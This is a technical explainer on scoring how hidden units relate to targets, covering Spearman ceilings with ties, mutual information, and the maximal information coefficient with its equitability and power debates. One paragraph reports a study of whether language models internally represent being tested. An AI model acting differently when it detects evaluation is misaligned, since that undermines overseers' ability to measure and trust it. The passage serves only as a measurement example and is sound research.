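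An imperfect detector scores a fraction of the ceiling that depends on P, the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. P is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a useless one, and ρ = √(3q(1 − q)) × (2P − 1). A perfect detector of a concept found in 0.1% of inputs has a ρ of 0.05. A unit with P = 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, has a ρ of 0.09 if its concept is found in half the inputs, so sorting units by ρ would rank it above the perfect detector.

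### Many zeros with a continuous target

Even with a continuous prediction, the problem remains if the unit is silent most of the time. Take a unit that is exactly zero for the lowest share p of predictions and rises steadily above that, so it follows the prediction perfectly wherever it is active. Its silent inputs share one rank, which reduces the variance of its ranks by a fraction p³, and ρ is √(1 − p³). With 80% of inputs silent that is 0.70, and with 99% it is 0.17. If the unit has small random activations instead of those zeros, ρ falls further, to 1 − p³, which is 0.49 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

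Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, derive such ceilings for variables with an excess of zeros. When the positive values are continuous, the ceiling is 1 − p³, where p is the larger of the two variables' shares of zeros. Their version of the coefficient compares randomly drawn observations and, unlike the full formula on averaged ranks, does not correct for ties. In one simulation where both variables were mostly zero, the average estimate was only 0.35, but the maximum was 0.40. In data on 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, 94% had made no motor claim and 91% had made no home claim. The correlation between the two numbers of claims was 0.0031, with a possible range of about −0.016 to 0.17. The ceiling explains little of this low value, because the correlation is weak even relative to the maximum.

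The result can depend heavily on which version of Spearman correlation a program computes. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) proves that the version without a correction for ties cannot exceed 0.75 for two yes-or-no variables, even if one is an exact copy of the other. The formula on averaged ranks gives 1 for an exact copy.

The same difficulty arises when the target is mostly zero. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether six open language models represent the fact that they are being tested. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates test prompts from ordinary user prompts, and measured each prompt's position along it. A second model scored each output from 0 to 3 for how far it stated that the prompt was a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs scored 0. Across all models and layers, the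 Spearman correlation between position and score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value.

The highest Spearman correlation was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, where about 5.3% of the outputs scored above 0. If each output counts as one pair and ties share their average rank, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.39 at that rate. A correlation of 0.188 then corresponds to P = 0.74, which is not negligible. However, Heidari and colleagues also tested random directions, and the best of these reached 0.134 for the same model, or about P = 0.67. In four of the six models, the real direction did no better than the random ones. This comparison is much better evidence of a weak relation than the small size of 0.188. In case the relation was not monotonic, Heidari and colleagues also computed mutual information, which was close to its random baseline.

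### Eighteen metrics compared

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) contains the largest comparison of such scores. It covers 18 metrics, most of them from earlier studies, that measure how well a concept such as "pets" describes a unit. Each metric computes a score from the unit's activations and the concept's labels. The paper tests whether each metric detects when a description is too narrow or too broad.

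Their introductory example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. They define recall as the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, so "pet" and "animal" both score perfectly. They define precision as the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, so "pet", "dog" and "cat" all score perfectly. Only "pet" scores perfectly on a metric that takes the overlap between the activating images and the concept's images and divides it by the number of images in either group.

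The missing-labels test starts with the correct labels for a unit and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, so the concept becomes too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, so the concept becomes too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in all tests. The units came from eight set-ups, including image classifiers, a network that recognises features of birds, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2.

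A second experiment used units whose function is known, mostly in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class or one word. It scored every unit against every concept and measured how well the metric put the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random one gives about 0. The last column below is the average over ten set-ups:

| Metric | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ordering of correct pairs |
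|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| P, the probability defined above | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| Spearman, half the sample from top activations | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |

Pearson correlation was one of five metrics that passed, and it had the best ordering. Spearman correlation failed both tests and had the worst ordering. Earlier work on sparse autoencoders had used the version in the last row, which draws half its inputs from those that activate the unit most. This makes the concept much less rare in the sample, which probably explains the improvement.

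Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the failures to rare concepts, as the derivation for the snow unit would suggest. In the network for birds, where every concept was present in at least 5% of the images, Spearman's score fell for 100% of the units when labels were missing and for 91% when there were extra labels. In GPT-2 small, it fell for 39% and 27%. They also simulated ideal units, whose activations match the labels exactly. With extra labels, the score always fell when the concept was present in 10% of inputs, but it fell in only 5.6% of cases when the concept was present in 1%.

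In the simulation, Pearson correlation passed every time and Spearman mostly failed, although the two should be equal when tied values are given their average rank. The activations and labels are both columns of zeros and ones, and ranking such a column with ties averaged only shifts and rescales it, which doesn't change the correlation. The paper defines ranks as running from 1 for the smallest element to n for the largest, so its program seems to have given tied inputs different ranks in some arbitrary order. When 99% of the labels are zero, that fills the label column with noise.

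The experiment on known units suggests how much ties matter. In the set-up with the 1,000 final-layer units of an ImageNet classifier and the true labels, P scored 0.94, Spearman 0.002 and Pearson 0.9998. Each ImageNet class is present in 0.1% of the images, so every concept has the same ceiling, and Spearman correlation with averaged ties would put the pairs in exactly the same order as P. Nearly all of Spearman's failure in this set-up therefore comes from the ties, and a small part comes from ignoring how large the activations are.

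Averaging would also help in the label tests. For an ideal unit with continuous activations and a 0.1% concept, ρ would fall from 0.055 to 0.039 in either test. That is a drop of 0.008 on the rescaled range, well over the threshold. But averaging does not remove the ceiling, so where common and rare concepts compete, a rare one will still get a low score however well the unit detects it.

The experiments are also limited in two ways. First, the label tests use yes-or-no concepts, which in most of the set-ups apply to few inputs. A network's numerical prediction, by contrast, usually has few ties, and if a unit responds over the whole range, there is no large block of irrelevant inputs to dominate the correlation. The results therefore don't settle whether Spearman is a good choice for a continuous prediction. Second, most of the units with known functions are in the final layer, and Oikarinen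 and colleagues warn that these may differ systematically from hidden units.

### Units for place and time in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used Spearman correlation with continuous targets. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and 31,321 songs, films and books, along with several other sets of places, people and headlines. For each input, they saved every layer's activations on the last token (a word or piece of a word). They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, or the date of each work or event, from all of a layer's activations.

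They looked for single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. For each one, they took the dot product of its weights with the saved activations and compared the result with the true location or date. The target is therefore a fact about the world, not the model's output. Some units followed it closely, including one in layer 19 of the smallest model (7 billion parameters) that had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

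Gurnee and Tegmark report the Spearman correlations for these units separately by type of entity, such as cities and natural landmarks. This is sensible because a pooled correlation can come entirely from differences between types. For example, suppose five books are followed by five songs, in order of release, with activations 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 for the books and 7, 10, 8, 6, 9 for the songs. Within each type ρ is 0, but for all ten together it is 0.76, only because the songs are newer and have higher activations. The units were sensitive to the target within all the types in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, so higher activation for one type cannot explain this sensitivity.

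Ranks suit this question because a model need not store dates in years or positions in degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the few combinations of units along which the activations vary most. As they added more combinations, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain. They interpret this to mean that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that a probe needs the additional parameters mainly to convert the model's own scale into degrees or years.

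They also tested the layer-19 unit by intervention. They gave the model prompts saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the unit's activation at a range of values. The model's most likely next digits changed in all three cases. They also set the unit to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. Of the ten tokens whose prediction this harmed most, two were digits of a year and seven were parts of titles, such as the name of a band's third album. This is compatible with a unit for dates, because knowing the date can help a model predict which album comes next. But one could not tell from the correlation of 0.77 that the unit would matter most for titles.

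## How the maximal information coefficient is computed

Unit B, which rises and then falls, has a Spearman correlation of 0. Mutual information can detect its peak, but the result depends on where the analyst puts the bin edges. To compute the maximal information coefficient (MIC), a program tries many sets of edges for both variables, adjusts the scores so that coarse and fine grids are comparable, and keeps the highest one.

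### Entropy and mutual information

If bin i contains a share pᵢ of the inputs, the entropy (the uncertainty about which bin a value falls in) is, in bits,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally full bins have an entropy of 1 bit. If one bin holds 99% of the inputs and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because guessing the fuller bin is nearly always right.

The mutual information between a binned activation a and a binned prediction t is

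I(a; t) = Σ p(a, t) log₂ [p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t))]

The sum runs over every combination of an activation bin and a prediction bin. The product p(a) p(t) is the share of inputs that a combination would contain if the two variables were unrelated. When every combination contains that share, all the logarithms are 0 and so is the mutual information.

Suppose that an analyst splits 100 inputs into low and high on both variables:

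| | Low prediction | High prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High activation | 10 | 40 |
| Low activation | 40 | 10 |

Each row and each column contains half the inputs, so if the variables were unrelated, every cell would contain 25. Each of the two cells with 40 inputs adds 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271 bits, and each of the two with 10 adds 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132 bits. The total is 0.278 bits.

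Subtracting entropies gives the same answer. Our uncertainty about the activation's row is 1 bit before we know the prediction. Knowing the prediction's column makes the odds 80 to 20, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.722 bits, a reduction of 0.278 bits.

### The grid search

Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets*, introduced MIC for data sets with tens of thousands of pairs of variables, far too many to inspect by eye. For a hidden unit and a network's predictions, the calculation goes like this:

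1. Plot each input as a point, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the activation on the vertical axis.
2. Choose a grid size of x columns by y rows. Move the grid lines, which need not be evenly spaced, until the mutual information between column and row is as high as possible.
3. Divide this mutual information by log₂ of x or y, whichever is smaller.
4. Repeat for every grid size with fewer than n^0.6 cells, where n is the number of inputs.
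5. Take the highest result.

As a formula, with I*(x, y) for the highest mutual information on any x-by-y grid,

MIC = max over xy < n^0.6 of I*(x, y) / log₂ min(x, y)

The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and a variable with k bins has an entropy of at most log₂ k.

*Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef et al., 2013) tested the procedure with each part removed. Without the division, curves that mostly rise could score above 1 because fine grids suit them, but sine waves could not because two rows and many columns capture them best. With only equal-count bins instead of movable grid lines, waves of varying length scored too low.

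Like Spearman correlation, MIC depends only on the order of the points along each axis, and swapping the two variables does not change it.

### Unit B on a grid

Suppose the network's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 10 over many inputs. As before, unit B's activation equals the prediction up to 5 and then falls back to 0 at the same rate. A two-by-two grid that splits the predictions at 5 gives a mutual information of 0 wherever the horizontal line is placed, because the activations on the left have the same distribution as those on the right.

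Three columns, with edges at predictions of 2.5 and 7.5, and two rows that meet at an activation of 2.5 work much better:

| | Prediction below 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 2.5 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Activation below 2.5 | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Each row contains half the inputs, so the uncertainty about the row is 1 bit. The column always determines the row, so knowing the column removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The smaller side of the grid is 2, so the mutual information is divided by log₂ 2, which is 1. The score is therefore 1, the highest possible.

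This calculation needs enough inputs, because their number limits how many cells a grid can have. With the eleven inputs in the original table, the limit is 11^0.6 ≈ 4.2 cells, which allows only two-by-two grids. The best of these for unit B puts predictions of 0 and 1 in the left column and activations of 0 and 1 in the lower row, and it scores 0.32. Unit A, whose activation is the square of the prediction, scores 0.99 on the same inputs, short of 1 only because eleven inputs can't be split into two equal groups. Unit B needs a grid of six cells, which requires at least 20 inputs.

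The best scores for different grid sizes also contain information about the shape of the curve. Unit B's best score on evenly spread inputs is only 0.32 with two columns and three rows instead of three columns and two rows. A curve that only rises or only falls would score the same with both grid sizes. Reshef and colleagues define the *maximum asymmetry score* as the largest difference between the best scores for any grid size and its transpose. It is 0.68 for unit B and 0 for unit A.

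### The shortcut for large searches

With 200 inputs, there are 37 allowed grid sizes. If no two points tie, the lines of a three-by-two grid can be placed in about 3.9 million ways, and those of a six-by-four grid in about 3 quadrillion. Programs that compute MIC therefore use dynamic programming to search only some of the possible grids.

The program divides one axis, say the activations, into rows with equal numbers of inputs. The mutual information is then the entropy of the rows minus a sum over the columns, where each column's term is its share of the inputs times the entropy of the rows within it. A column's term does not depend on where the other columns begin or end, so the best three columns up to a given vertical line consist of the best two columns up to some earlier line, plus one more column. The program works from left to right and stores the best result for each line, which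 avoids trying every combination. It then repeats the search with the axes swapped.

The program also limits where the lines between columns can go. It first cuts the axis into about c times x slices with equal numbers of points, where c is 15 by default, and then merges them into x columns.

Using equal-count rows doesn't lower unit B's score, because its two rows already meet at the median activation, but it can lower the scores of other relations. Reshef and colleagues (2013) tried a more thorough search for grids with two or three rows, building the rows from 20 thin slices instead of fixing them in advance. This brought the scores of equally noisy curves of different shapes closer together, so some of the differences between shapes in published MIC values come from using equal-count rows.

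They also timed the program at its default settings and at faster ones, with an exponent of 0.55 and c = 5. These are the average times for two unrelated variables:

| Inputs | Cell limit, exponent 0.6 | Time | Cell limit, exponent 0.55 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 0.03 s | 18 | 0.002 s |
| 1,000 | 63 | 0.86 s | 44 | 0.04 s |
| 10,000 | 251 | 59 s | 158 | 1.7 s |

At those speeds, scoring a layer of 4,096 units against one target on 10,000 inputs would take about 67 hours with the default settings and 2 hours with the faster ones. The faster settings did not noticeably affect how evenly MIC scored relationships of different shapes.

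### The cell limit

The analyst can change the cell limit, and the exponent of 0.6 is a rule of thumb. Some limit is necessary because, without one, a grid over 200 inputs could have 200 columns, with one input in each, and two rows split at the median. The column would then always determine the row, so any two variables would score 1, even if they were unrelated.

A low limit instead makes MIC miss complicated curves. With a limit of 24 cells, a grid with two rows can have at most 12 columns, so a unit whose activation rises and falls many times would not get its full score. The problem is severe in small samples. Reshef and colleagues applied MIC to the activity of yeast genes at 24 points in time, where the limit is 6.7 cells. Only 5% of the genes had significant scores after correction for the number of genes tested.

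Two analysts who use different exponents can get different scores from the same recordings, so a published score should come with its exponent, its value of c and the number of inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) shows that these scores all estimate one underlying quantity, MIC\*, which is the value that MIC approaches as the number of inputs grows. The settings affect how far an estimate tends to be from MIC\* and how much it varies between samples, but they don't change MIC\* itself.

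The same paper introduces two new estimators. The first, MICe, has an efficient, exact algorithm, whereas the original program used only a heuristic. MICe uses equal-count bins on one axis and searches for the best edges on the other. For unit B, four equal-count columns have edges at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. With two rows that meet at 2.5, they again give a score of 1, though the grid needs eight cells instead of six. The second estimator, MICd, estimates the smooth distribution the points came from, then computes that distribution's score. Reshef and colleagues (2015) report that MICe is faster than the original, better at detecting weak relations and more consistent across shapes of relation, so it is the better default for a new analysis. Other researchers have proposed variants such as BackMIC and ChiMIC.

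MIC\* differs from mutual information. Reshef and colleagues state explicitly that MIC is not an estimator of mutual information, although *Distance Correlation Methods for Discovering Associations in Large Astrophysical Databases* (2013) describes it as one. With many evenly spread inputs, unit A's mutual information is 1 bit on a two-by-two grid, 2 bits on a four-by-four grid and 3 bits on an eight-by-eight grid, and it keeps growing as the grid gets finer. After the division, all these grids score 1.

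### What Reshef and colleagues claimed

The 2011 paper claims that, as the number of inputs grows, MIC approaches 1 for noiseless functions and 0 for independent variables. It also claims that MIC roughly equals R² for noisy functions. Here, R² is the share of the variance in activations that the tuning curve explains.

Reshef and colleagues proved the first two claims. They also proved a lower bound on MIC that depends on R², but their evidence for the rough equality comes from simulations, in which they added increasing amounts of noise to 27 combinations of curve and sample size. A straight line and a sine wave, both with an R² of 0.80, received nearly the same score. Reshef and colleagues call this property equitability, and other statisticians soon disputed how well MIC achieves it.

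The claim about independent variables applies only to large samples. The paper's comparison of noiseless curves includes random data as a baseline, and these data had a maximal information coefficient of 0.18 and a Spearman correlation of −0.02. An analyst used to correlation coefficients might easily mistake 0.18 for a weak relation.

The claim about noiseless functions holds only if the function is not constant over any interval. Many ReLU units break this condition because they output zero over a wide range of predictions. Take the unit from the previous section that outputs zero for the lowest 80% of predictions and rises steadily above that. No grid line can separate the tied zeros. The best grid puts them in one row and all the positive activations in another, and its score is the entropy of an 80–20 split, or 0.72. Adding rows would lower the score because the divisor would grow more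 than the mutual information. If the unit outputs zero for 99% of predictions, its score is 0.08. The corresponding Spearman correlations were 0.70 and 0.17, so switching to MIC does not fix the low scores of rarely active units.

A rare yes-or-no target has the same effect. The unit that detected snow perfectly in 10 of 1,000 images has a MIC of 0.08, because the label has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Its squared Pearson correlation with the label is about 0.92, so MIC is far below R² here. Recording the weighted sum before ReLU can raise the score of a mostly silent unit if that sum still varies with the prediction when it is negative. It can't raise the snow detector's score, which is limited by how rarely the label is positive.

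Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies would give the snow detector a score of 1. Reshef and colleagues (2013) considered this alternative for a similar pattern, in which some inputs are low on both variables and the rest are high on both. They rejected it because the score would stay at 1 as the share of low inputs shrank, then drop to 0 when none were left. The normalization they chose makes MIC change smoothly, but it also gives rare features low scores.

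### Subtracting the linear part

A high MIC does not show what type of relation it has detected, as *Measure of Dependence for Financial Time-Series* (2023) points out. To check quickly whether the relation is linear, Reshef and colleagues suggest subtracting the squared Pearson correlation from the MIC. The difference, MIC − r², is near 0 for a straight line and large for a strong relation that a straight line fits badly. With many evenly spread inputs, it is 1 − 0 = 1 for unit B and 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 for unit A. *Machine-assisted discovery of relationships in astronomy* (2013) gives an example with a MIC of 0.836 and a linear coefficient of 0.068.

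Reshef and colleagues applied the subtraction to 357 health, economic and political indicators for the world's countries. One of the pairs it flagged was income and obesity among women. In most countries, obesity rose and then fell with income, but a group of Pacific island nations, where obesity is a sign of status, formed a separate upward trend. A hidden unit could produce a similar plot if its activation were related to the prediction in one way for news articles and in another for recipes. The subtraction would flag this unit, but only a plot that marks the two kinds of text would show why.

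The difference is useful only when MIC is clearly above its chance level. Random data with a MIC of 0.18 and almost no linear correlation would have a difference of about 0.18. In a study of gut bacteria, Reshef and colleagues first discarded every pair whose MIC was not significant, which left 9,472 of about 22 million pairs. They then examined the pairs with a difference above 0.2. Rare features can make the difference too low. For the snow detector it is 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, which gives no information about the shape of the relation.

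### Published uses on hidden units

Few published studies apply MIC to hidden units, and none appears to use it to compare those units with the network's own predictions. In the clearest example, *An Ecologically-Informed Deep Learning Framework for Interpretable and Validatable Habitat Mapping*, Benavides-Martínez, Portilla-Cabrera and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer, on 33 properties of the seafloor off Colombia's Pacific coast. One branch compressed 15 chemical and biological properties into a single hidden unit, and the other compressed 18 properties of terrain and water movement into a second unit.

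The team computed MIC between each of the two units and each of the 33 properties, using the default exponent of 0.6 and c = 15, and gave each score the sign of the Spearman correlation. The chemical and biological unit scored 0.978 with salinity and −0.985 with the growth of plant plankton (net primary productivity). Its average score, ignoring signs, was 0.713 for properties in its own branch and 0.391 for those in the other. The terrain unit was much less specialised, with averages of 0.436 and 0.411.

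The first unit scored 0.978 with salinity, but it also scored 0.888 with nitrate and −0.943 with temperature. All these properties change together between the coast and the deep ocean, so the scores don't show that the unit detects salinity in particular. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues sensibly interpret it as following a gradient from waters rich in nutrients to waters with a lot of photosynthesis. Giving the coefficient the sign of the Spearman correlation works for a gradient like this one. The sign would be arbitrary for a unit whose activation peaks in the middle of a property's range, because its Spearman correlation can be slightly above or below 0 by chance.

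MIC was most informative when the team compared the two hidden units. Their Pearson correlation across 1,223 locations was −0.276, so a straight line accounts for only 7.6% of the variance, but their MIC was 0.607. The difference MIC − r² is about 0.53, which suggests a substantial non-linear relation. During training, the team had penalised the product of the two activations at each location to keep the units separate. This penalty can't guarantee independence, because if exactly one unit were active at each location, the product would always be zero, yet you could tell from one unit's activity whether the other was silent.

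The network received transformed versions of these targets directly as input, so high scores are less surprising than they would be for a quantity it had to compute. Neighbouring locations also tend to have similar properties, so 1,223 locations provide less independent evidence than 1,223 unrelated inputs would.

*PCACE* (2021) comes closer to comparing units with predictions, but uses a different measure, *maximal correlation*, to rank the units of an image network against the network's score for a class. Maximal correlation is the highest Pearson correlation that any transformations of the two variables can produce. For unit B, folding the range of predictions in half at 5 makes each prediction equal to the activation, so the maximal correlation is 1. The measure can therefore detect a peak, as MIC can.

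Other studies still use ordinary correlation for this comparison. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports such correlations for a recurrent network that reconstructed the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems. The network had two groups of hidden units. Units in one group correlated strongly with the Rössler output and weakly with the Lorenz output, and the other group showed the opposite pattern. The strong correlations are good evidence of a relation, but a unit with a weak correlation could still have a peaked relation to the output, like unit B's.

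MIC could also help explain a result in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper analyses a network that plays the video game Pong at an expert level with only three active units in one of its layers. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates how well the game will go from each position. The units' linear correlations with this estimate were 0.513, 0.277 and 0.516, so separate straight-line fits explain 26%, 8% and 27% of the estimate's variance. A small neural network that took all three units as input explained 99.3%, but it could both combine the units and fit curves to them. If one of the units had a MIC near 1 with the estimate, its low linear correlation would be mostly due to a nonlinear relationship. If all three MIC scores were low, the small network's success would probably depend on combining the units.

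## What a MIC score does and does not show

An analyst who sorts a layer's units by MIC needs scores that are comparable across response shapes. If rising curves scored higher than peaked ones, rising units that follow the prediction loosely could rank above a peaked unit that follows it closely. In 2011 Reshef and colleagues claimed that MIC is equitable, meaning it gives similar scores to equally noisy relations of any shape. Critics then proved that no useful measure can be perfectly equitable, and showed that MIC often misses weak relations. For hidden units, an even bigger problem is that MIC gives low scores to rare features.

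### Why perfect equitability is impossible

Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, first made the claim precise. Suppose a unit's activation is a function f of the prediction t, plus noise that may depend on t only through f(t). Let R² be the squared Pearson correlation between f(t) and the activation. Kinney and Atwal call a measure D equitable if, with unlimited data, D = g(R²), where g is the same function for every f.

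They proved that a measure can satisfy this definition only if it gives every relation the same score. The proof works because there are many ways to split the same data into a curve and noise. Take a unit whose activation equals the prediction, with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. All of these descriptions fit it exactly:

| Curve | Noise | R² |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 |
| t² | t − t² | 0.94 |
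| t, with the two halves of its range swapped | the remaining difference | 0.25 |

No curve has the same height at two different predictions, so the height determines t, and any noise that depends on t depends only on the height. The definition therefore allows all three. But D is a function of the data points, which are the same in every row, so g must have the same value at 1, 0.94 and 0.25. Cutting the range into more pieces and shuffling them brings R² as close to 0 as we like. The same method works on data that are already noisy, so g must be constant.

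### What the reply preserves

Reshef and colleagues replied that the proof allows very strange noise. In the second row of the table, the noise is positive at every prediction between 0 and 1, so it bends the curve instead of scattering activations around it. If the noise must average zero at every prediction, the curve can only be the unit's tuning curve, so there is only one way to split the data into curve and noise, and the proof fails. The noise in the 2011 simulations met this condition. Reshef and colleagues added that they had claimed only approximate equitability, which the proof does not rule out.

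Even with this restriction on the noise, MIC is not perfectly equitable. Kinney and Atwal point out that stretching the activations without changing their order changes R² but not MIC. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 or 2, equally often, when the prediction is low, and 1 or 3, equally often, when it is high. Its tuning curve explains 20% of the variance in its activation. If every 3 becomes a 10, the curve explains 32%, but MIC stays the same. The stretched activations scatter more at high predictions, whereas the noise in the 2011 simulations had the same spread everywhere. ReLU units often have uneven scatter because their activations can't fall below zero, so good results in those simulations may not carry over to them.

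Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power*, formally define approximate equitability. For any score, the *interpretable interval* is the range of R² values that could plausibly have produced it, given all the curves under consideration. If a score of 0.6 could come from a straight line with an R² of 0.55 or a sine wave with an R² of 0.75, the interval is at least 0.2 wide. The narrower a measure's widest interval, the more equitable the measure. Reshef and colleagues also prove that having narrow intervals is equivalent to being able to distinguish strong relations from weaker ones, whatever their shapes.

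The same team compared measures on this basis in a large simulation (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015, *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*). They used 16 to 21 curves, 12 combinations of noise and spacing, and samples of 250, 500 and 5,000 points. The newer estimator MICe was the most equitable measure in 32 of the 36 settings. An estimate of mutual information was slightly better in the other four, which all had 5,000 points and noise only in the vertical variable.

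Those four settings most resemble a hidden unit plotted against the network's own prediction. The analyst knows each prediction exactly, so all the scatter is in the activation, and recording 5,000 inputs is usually easy. MICe has a clearer advantage when data are scarce or the target itself is noisy, as human ratings are.

The choice of curves also matters. Reshef and colleagues looked for a set that was broad enough to be interesting but still allowed some equitability, because every measure performed badly on certain curves. They partly addressed this concern in *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) by testing 160 randomly generated curves. MICe again did better than mutual information, distance correlation and maximal correlation.

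### A definition that mutual information satisfies

Kinney and Atwal proposed a consistency requirement to replace the comparison with R². Suppose a unit's activation depends on the prediction t only through some function f(t). A measure is *self-equitable* if it gives the activation the same score with t as with f(t). For example, unit B peaks at a prediction of 5 and depends only on how far the prediction is from 5. A self-equitable measure would give the same score to its activation paired with the prediction and to its activation paired with that distance, even after adding noise to the activation.

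This requirement follows from the *data processing inequality*, which holds for mutual information. Under this inequality, if t affects the activation a only through an intermediate quantity z, then t can't share more information with a than z does. Here t affects a only through f(t), so t can't share more information with a than f(t) does. Since f(t) is computed from t, it can't share more than t does either, so the two amounts must be equal.

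MIC fails the requirement, and it can also be 1 when noise destroys most of the information. Suppose a unit's activation is a random number between 0 and 0.5 when the prediction is in the lower half of its range, and between 0.5 and 1 when it is in the upper half. A two-by-two grid captures 1 bit, so MIC is 1, the same as for a unit that copies the prediction. The noisy unit's tuning curve explains only 75% of the variance in its activations, so R² is 0.75, far below MIC, even though the scatter is the same at every prediction.

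Kinney and Atwal also repeated the 2011 simulations with 5,000 points instead of 250 to 1,000. For relations with an R² below about 0.5, MIC now depended clearly on whether the curve was monotonic, while mutual information followed R² closely. But they had reduced the smoothing in the mutual information estimator to the minimum, and Reshef and colleagues found that this made its scores vary widely between samples. When Reshef and colleagues used the usual smoothing and added noise to both variables, relations with the same R² could differ by 0.65 in mutual information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. So neither measure is reliably equitable, and which does better depends largely on the type of noise.

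### Detecting weak relations

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real relation, at a fixed rate of false alarms. In *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, Simon and Tibshirani (2014) compared the power of MIC, Pearson correlation and distance correlation, a measure based on the distances between pairs of points. They simulated eight relations with increasing noise, ran 500 simulations to estimate power, and set the cutoffs using data in which the variables were unrelated. MIC had less power than distance correlation for every relation except a high-frequency sine wave. For a straight line, it also had less power than Pearson correlation.

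Simon and Tibshirani warned that MIC's low power would produce too many false positives in large searches. Reshef and colleagues objected that, with a proper cutoff, low power means missed relations, not more false alarms. Both are right, because low power raises the share of flagged units that are false without raising their number. Suppose that 50 of a layer's 1,000 units are related to the target, and a test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will flag about 48 unrelated units whatever its power. With 80% power it also flags 40 related units, so 54% of the flagged units are false. With 20% power it flags only 10 related units, and 83% are false.

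*The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) supports the criticism with a simulation of eight relations at sixty noise levels. It introduces a modified MIC that had more power than the original for many relations, but generally slightly less than distance correlation.

Some of the weakness comes from MIC's default settings. Reshef and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 points per sample and the best settings for each measure. Lowering the exponent in MIC's cell limit improved its power considerably, but the best exponent for detecting relations was not the best for ranking them fairly. They also tested the *total information coefficient* (TIC), which adds up the best scores for all the grid sizes instead of keeping only the highest. TIC was one of the two most powerful measures overall. Computing it takes almost no extra computation once a program has computed MICe, so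 Reshef and colleagues suggest using TIC to discard unrelated pairs and MICe to rank the rest.

Their rankings depend heavily on which relations they test. They ranked twelve measures, counting default MIC separately, by how weak a relation each could detect half the time. Default MIC came eighth and distance correlation tenth. Without the high-frequency sine wave and a circle, distance correlation rose to third and default MIC fell to eleventh. The second ranking is more relevant to an analyst who expects units to respond smoothly.

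The differences were smaller in real gene data that Reshef and colleagues cite. A grid-based test related to TIC found 3,312 significant relations. Distance correlation on ranks also found 86% of these, and Spearman correlation found 74%.

### Scores that depend on the number of inputs

Unrelated variables have positive MIC scores in any finite sample, because mutual information can't be negative and MIC keeps the highest result from many grids. For 200 inputs on a fixed grid of two rows and 12 columns, the standard approximation for chance information gives an average of about 0.04 bits. With 10,000 inputs, the default cell limit allows 125 columns, and the average is about 0.009 bits. Fifty times as many inputs therefore reduce this bias by a factor of only about 4.4, since the grids also get finer. Searching for the best grid increases the bias, and the random data in the 2011 paper scored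 0.18.

A unit's score on 200 inputs is therefore not comparable with another unit's score on 10,000. Changing the cell limit doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with 500 points, Reshef and colleagues found that high limits inflate the scores of weak relations and low limits reduce the scores of strong ones.

The limit can also hide a perfect relation. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to its maximum and falls back 50 times across the range of predictions. A grid with two rows needs 101 columns to separate the high and low stretches, but with 200 inputs it can have only 12. At best, it isolates about 11 neighbouring stretches and puts the rest in one wide column, which gives a score of about 0.1 and makes the unit look unrelated to the prediction. With roughly 7,000 inputs or more, the grid can have enough columns, and the same unit scores 1.

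### No sign, shape or direction

A rising unit, a falling unit and the peaked unit B can all have a MIC of 1, so the score alone doesn't show whether a higher activation goes with a higher or a lower output. MIC also stays the same when the two variables are swapped, so a unit can score 1 even if, as with B, the prediction can't be read reliably from its activation.

### A perfect detector with a score of 0.08

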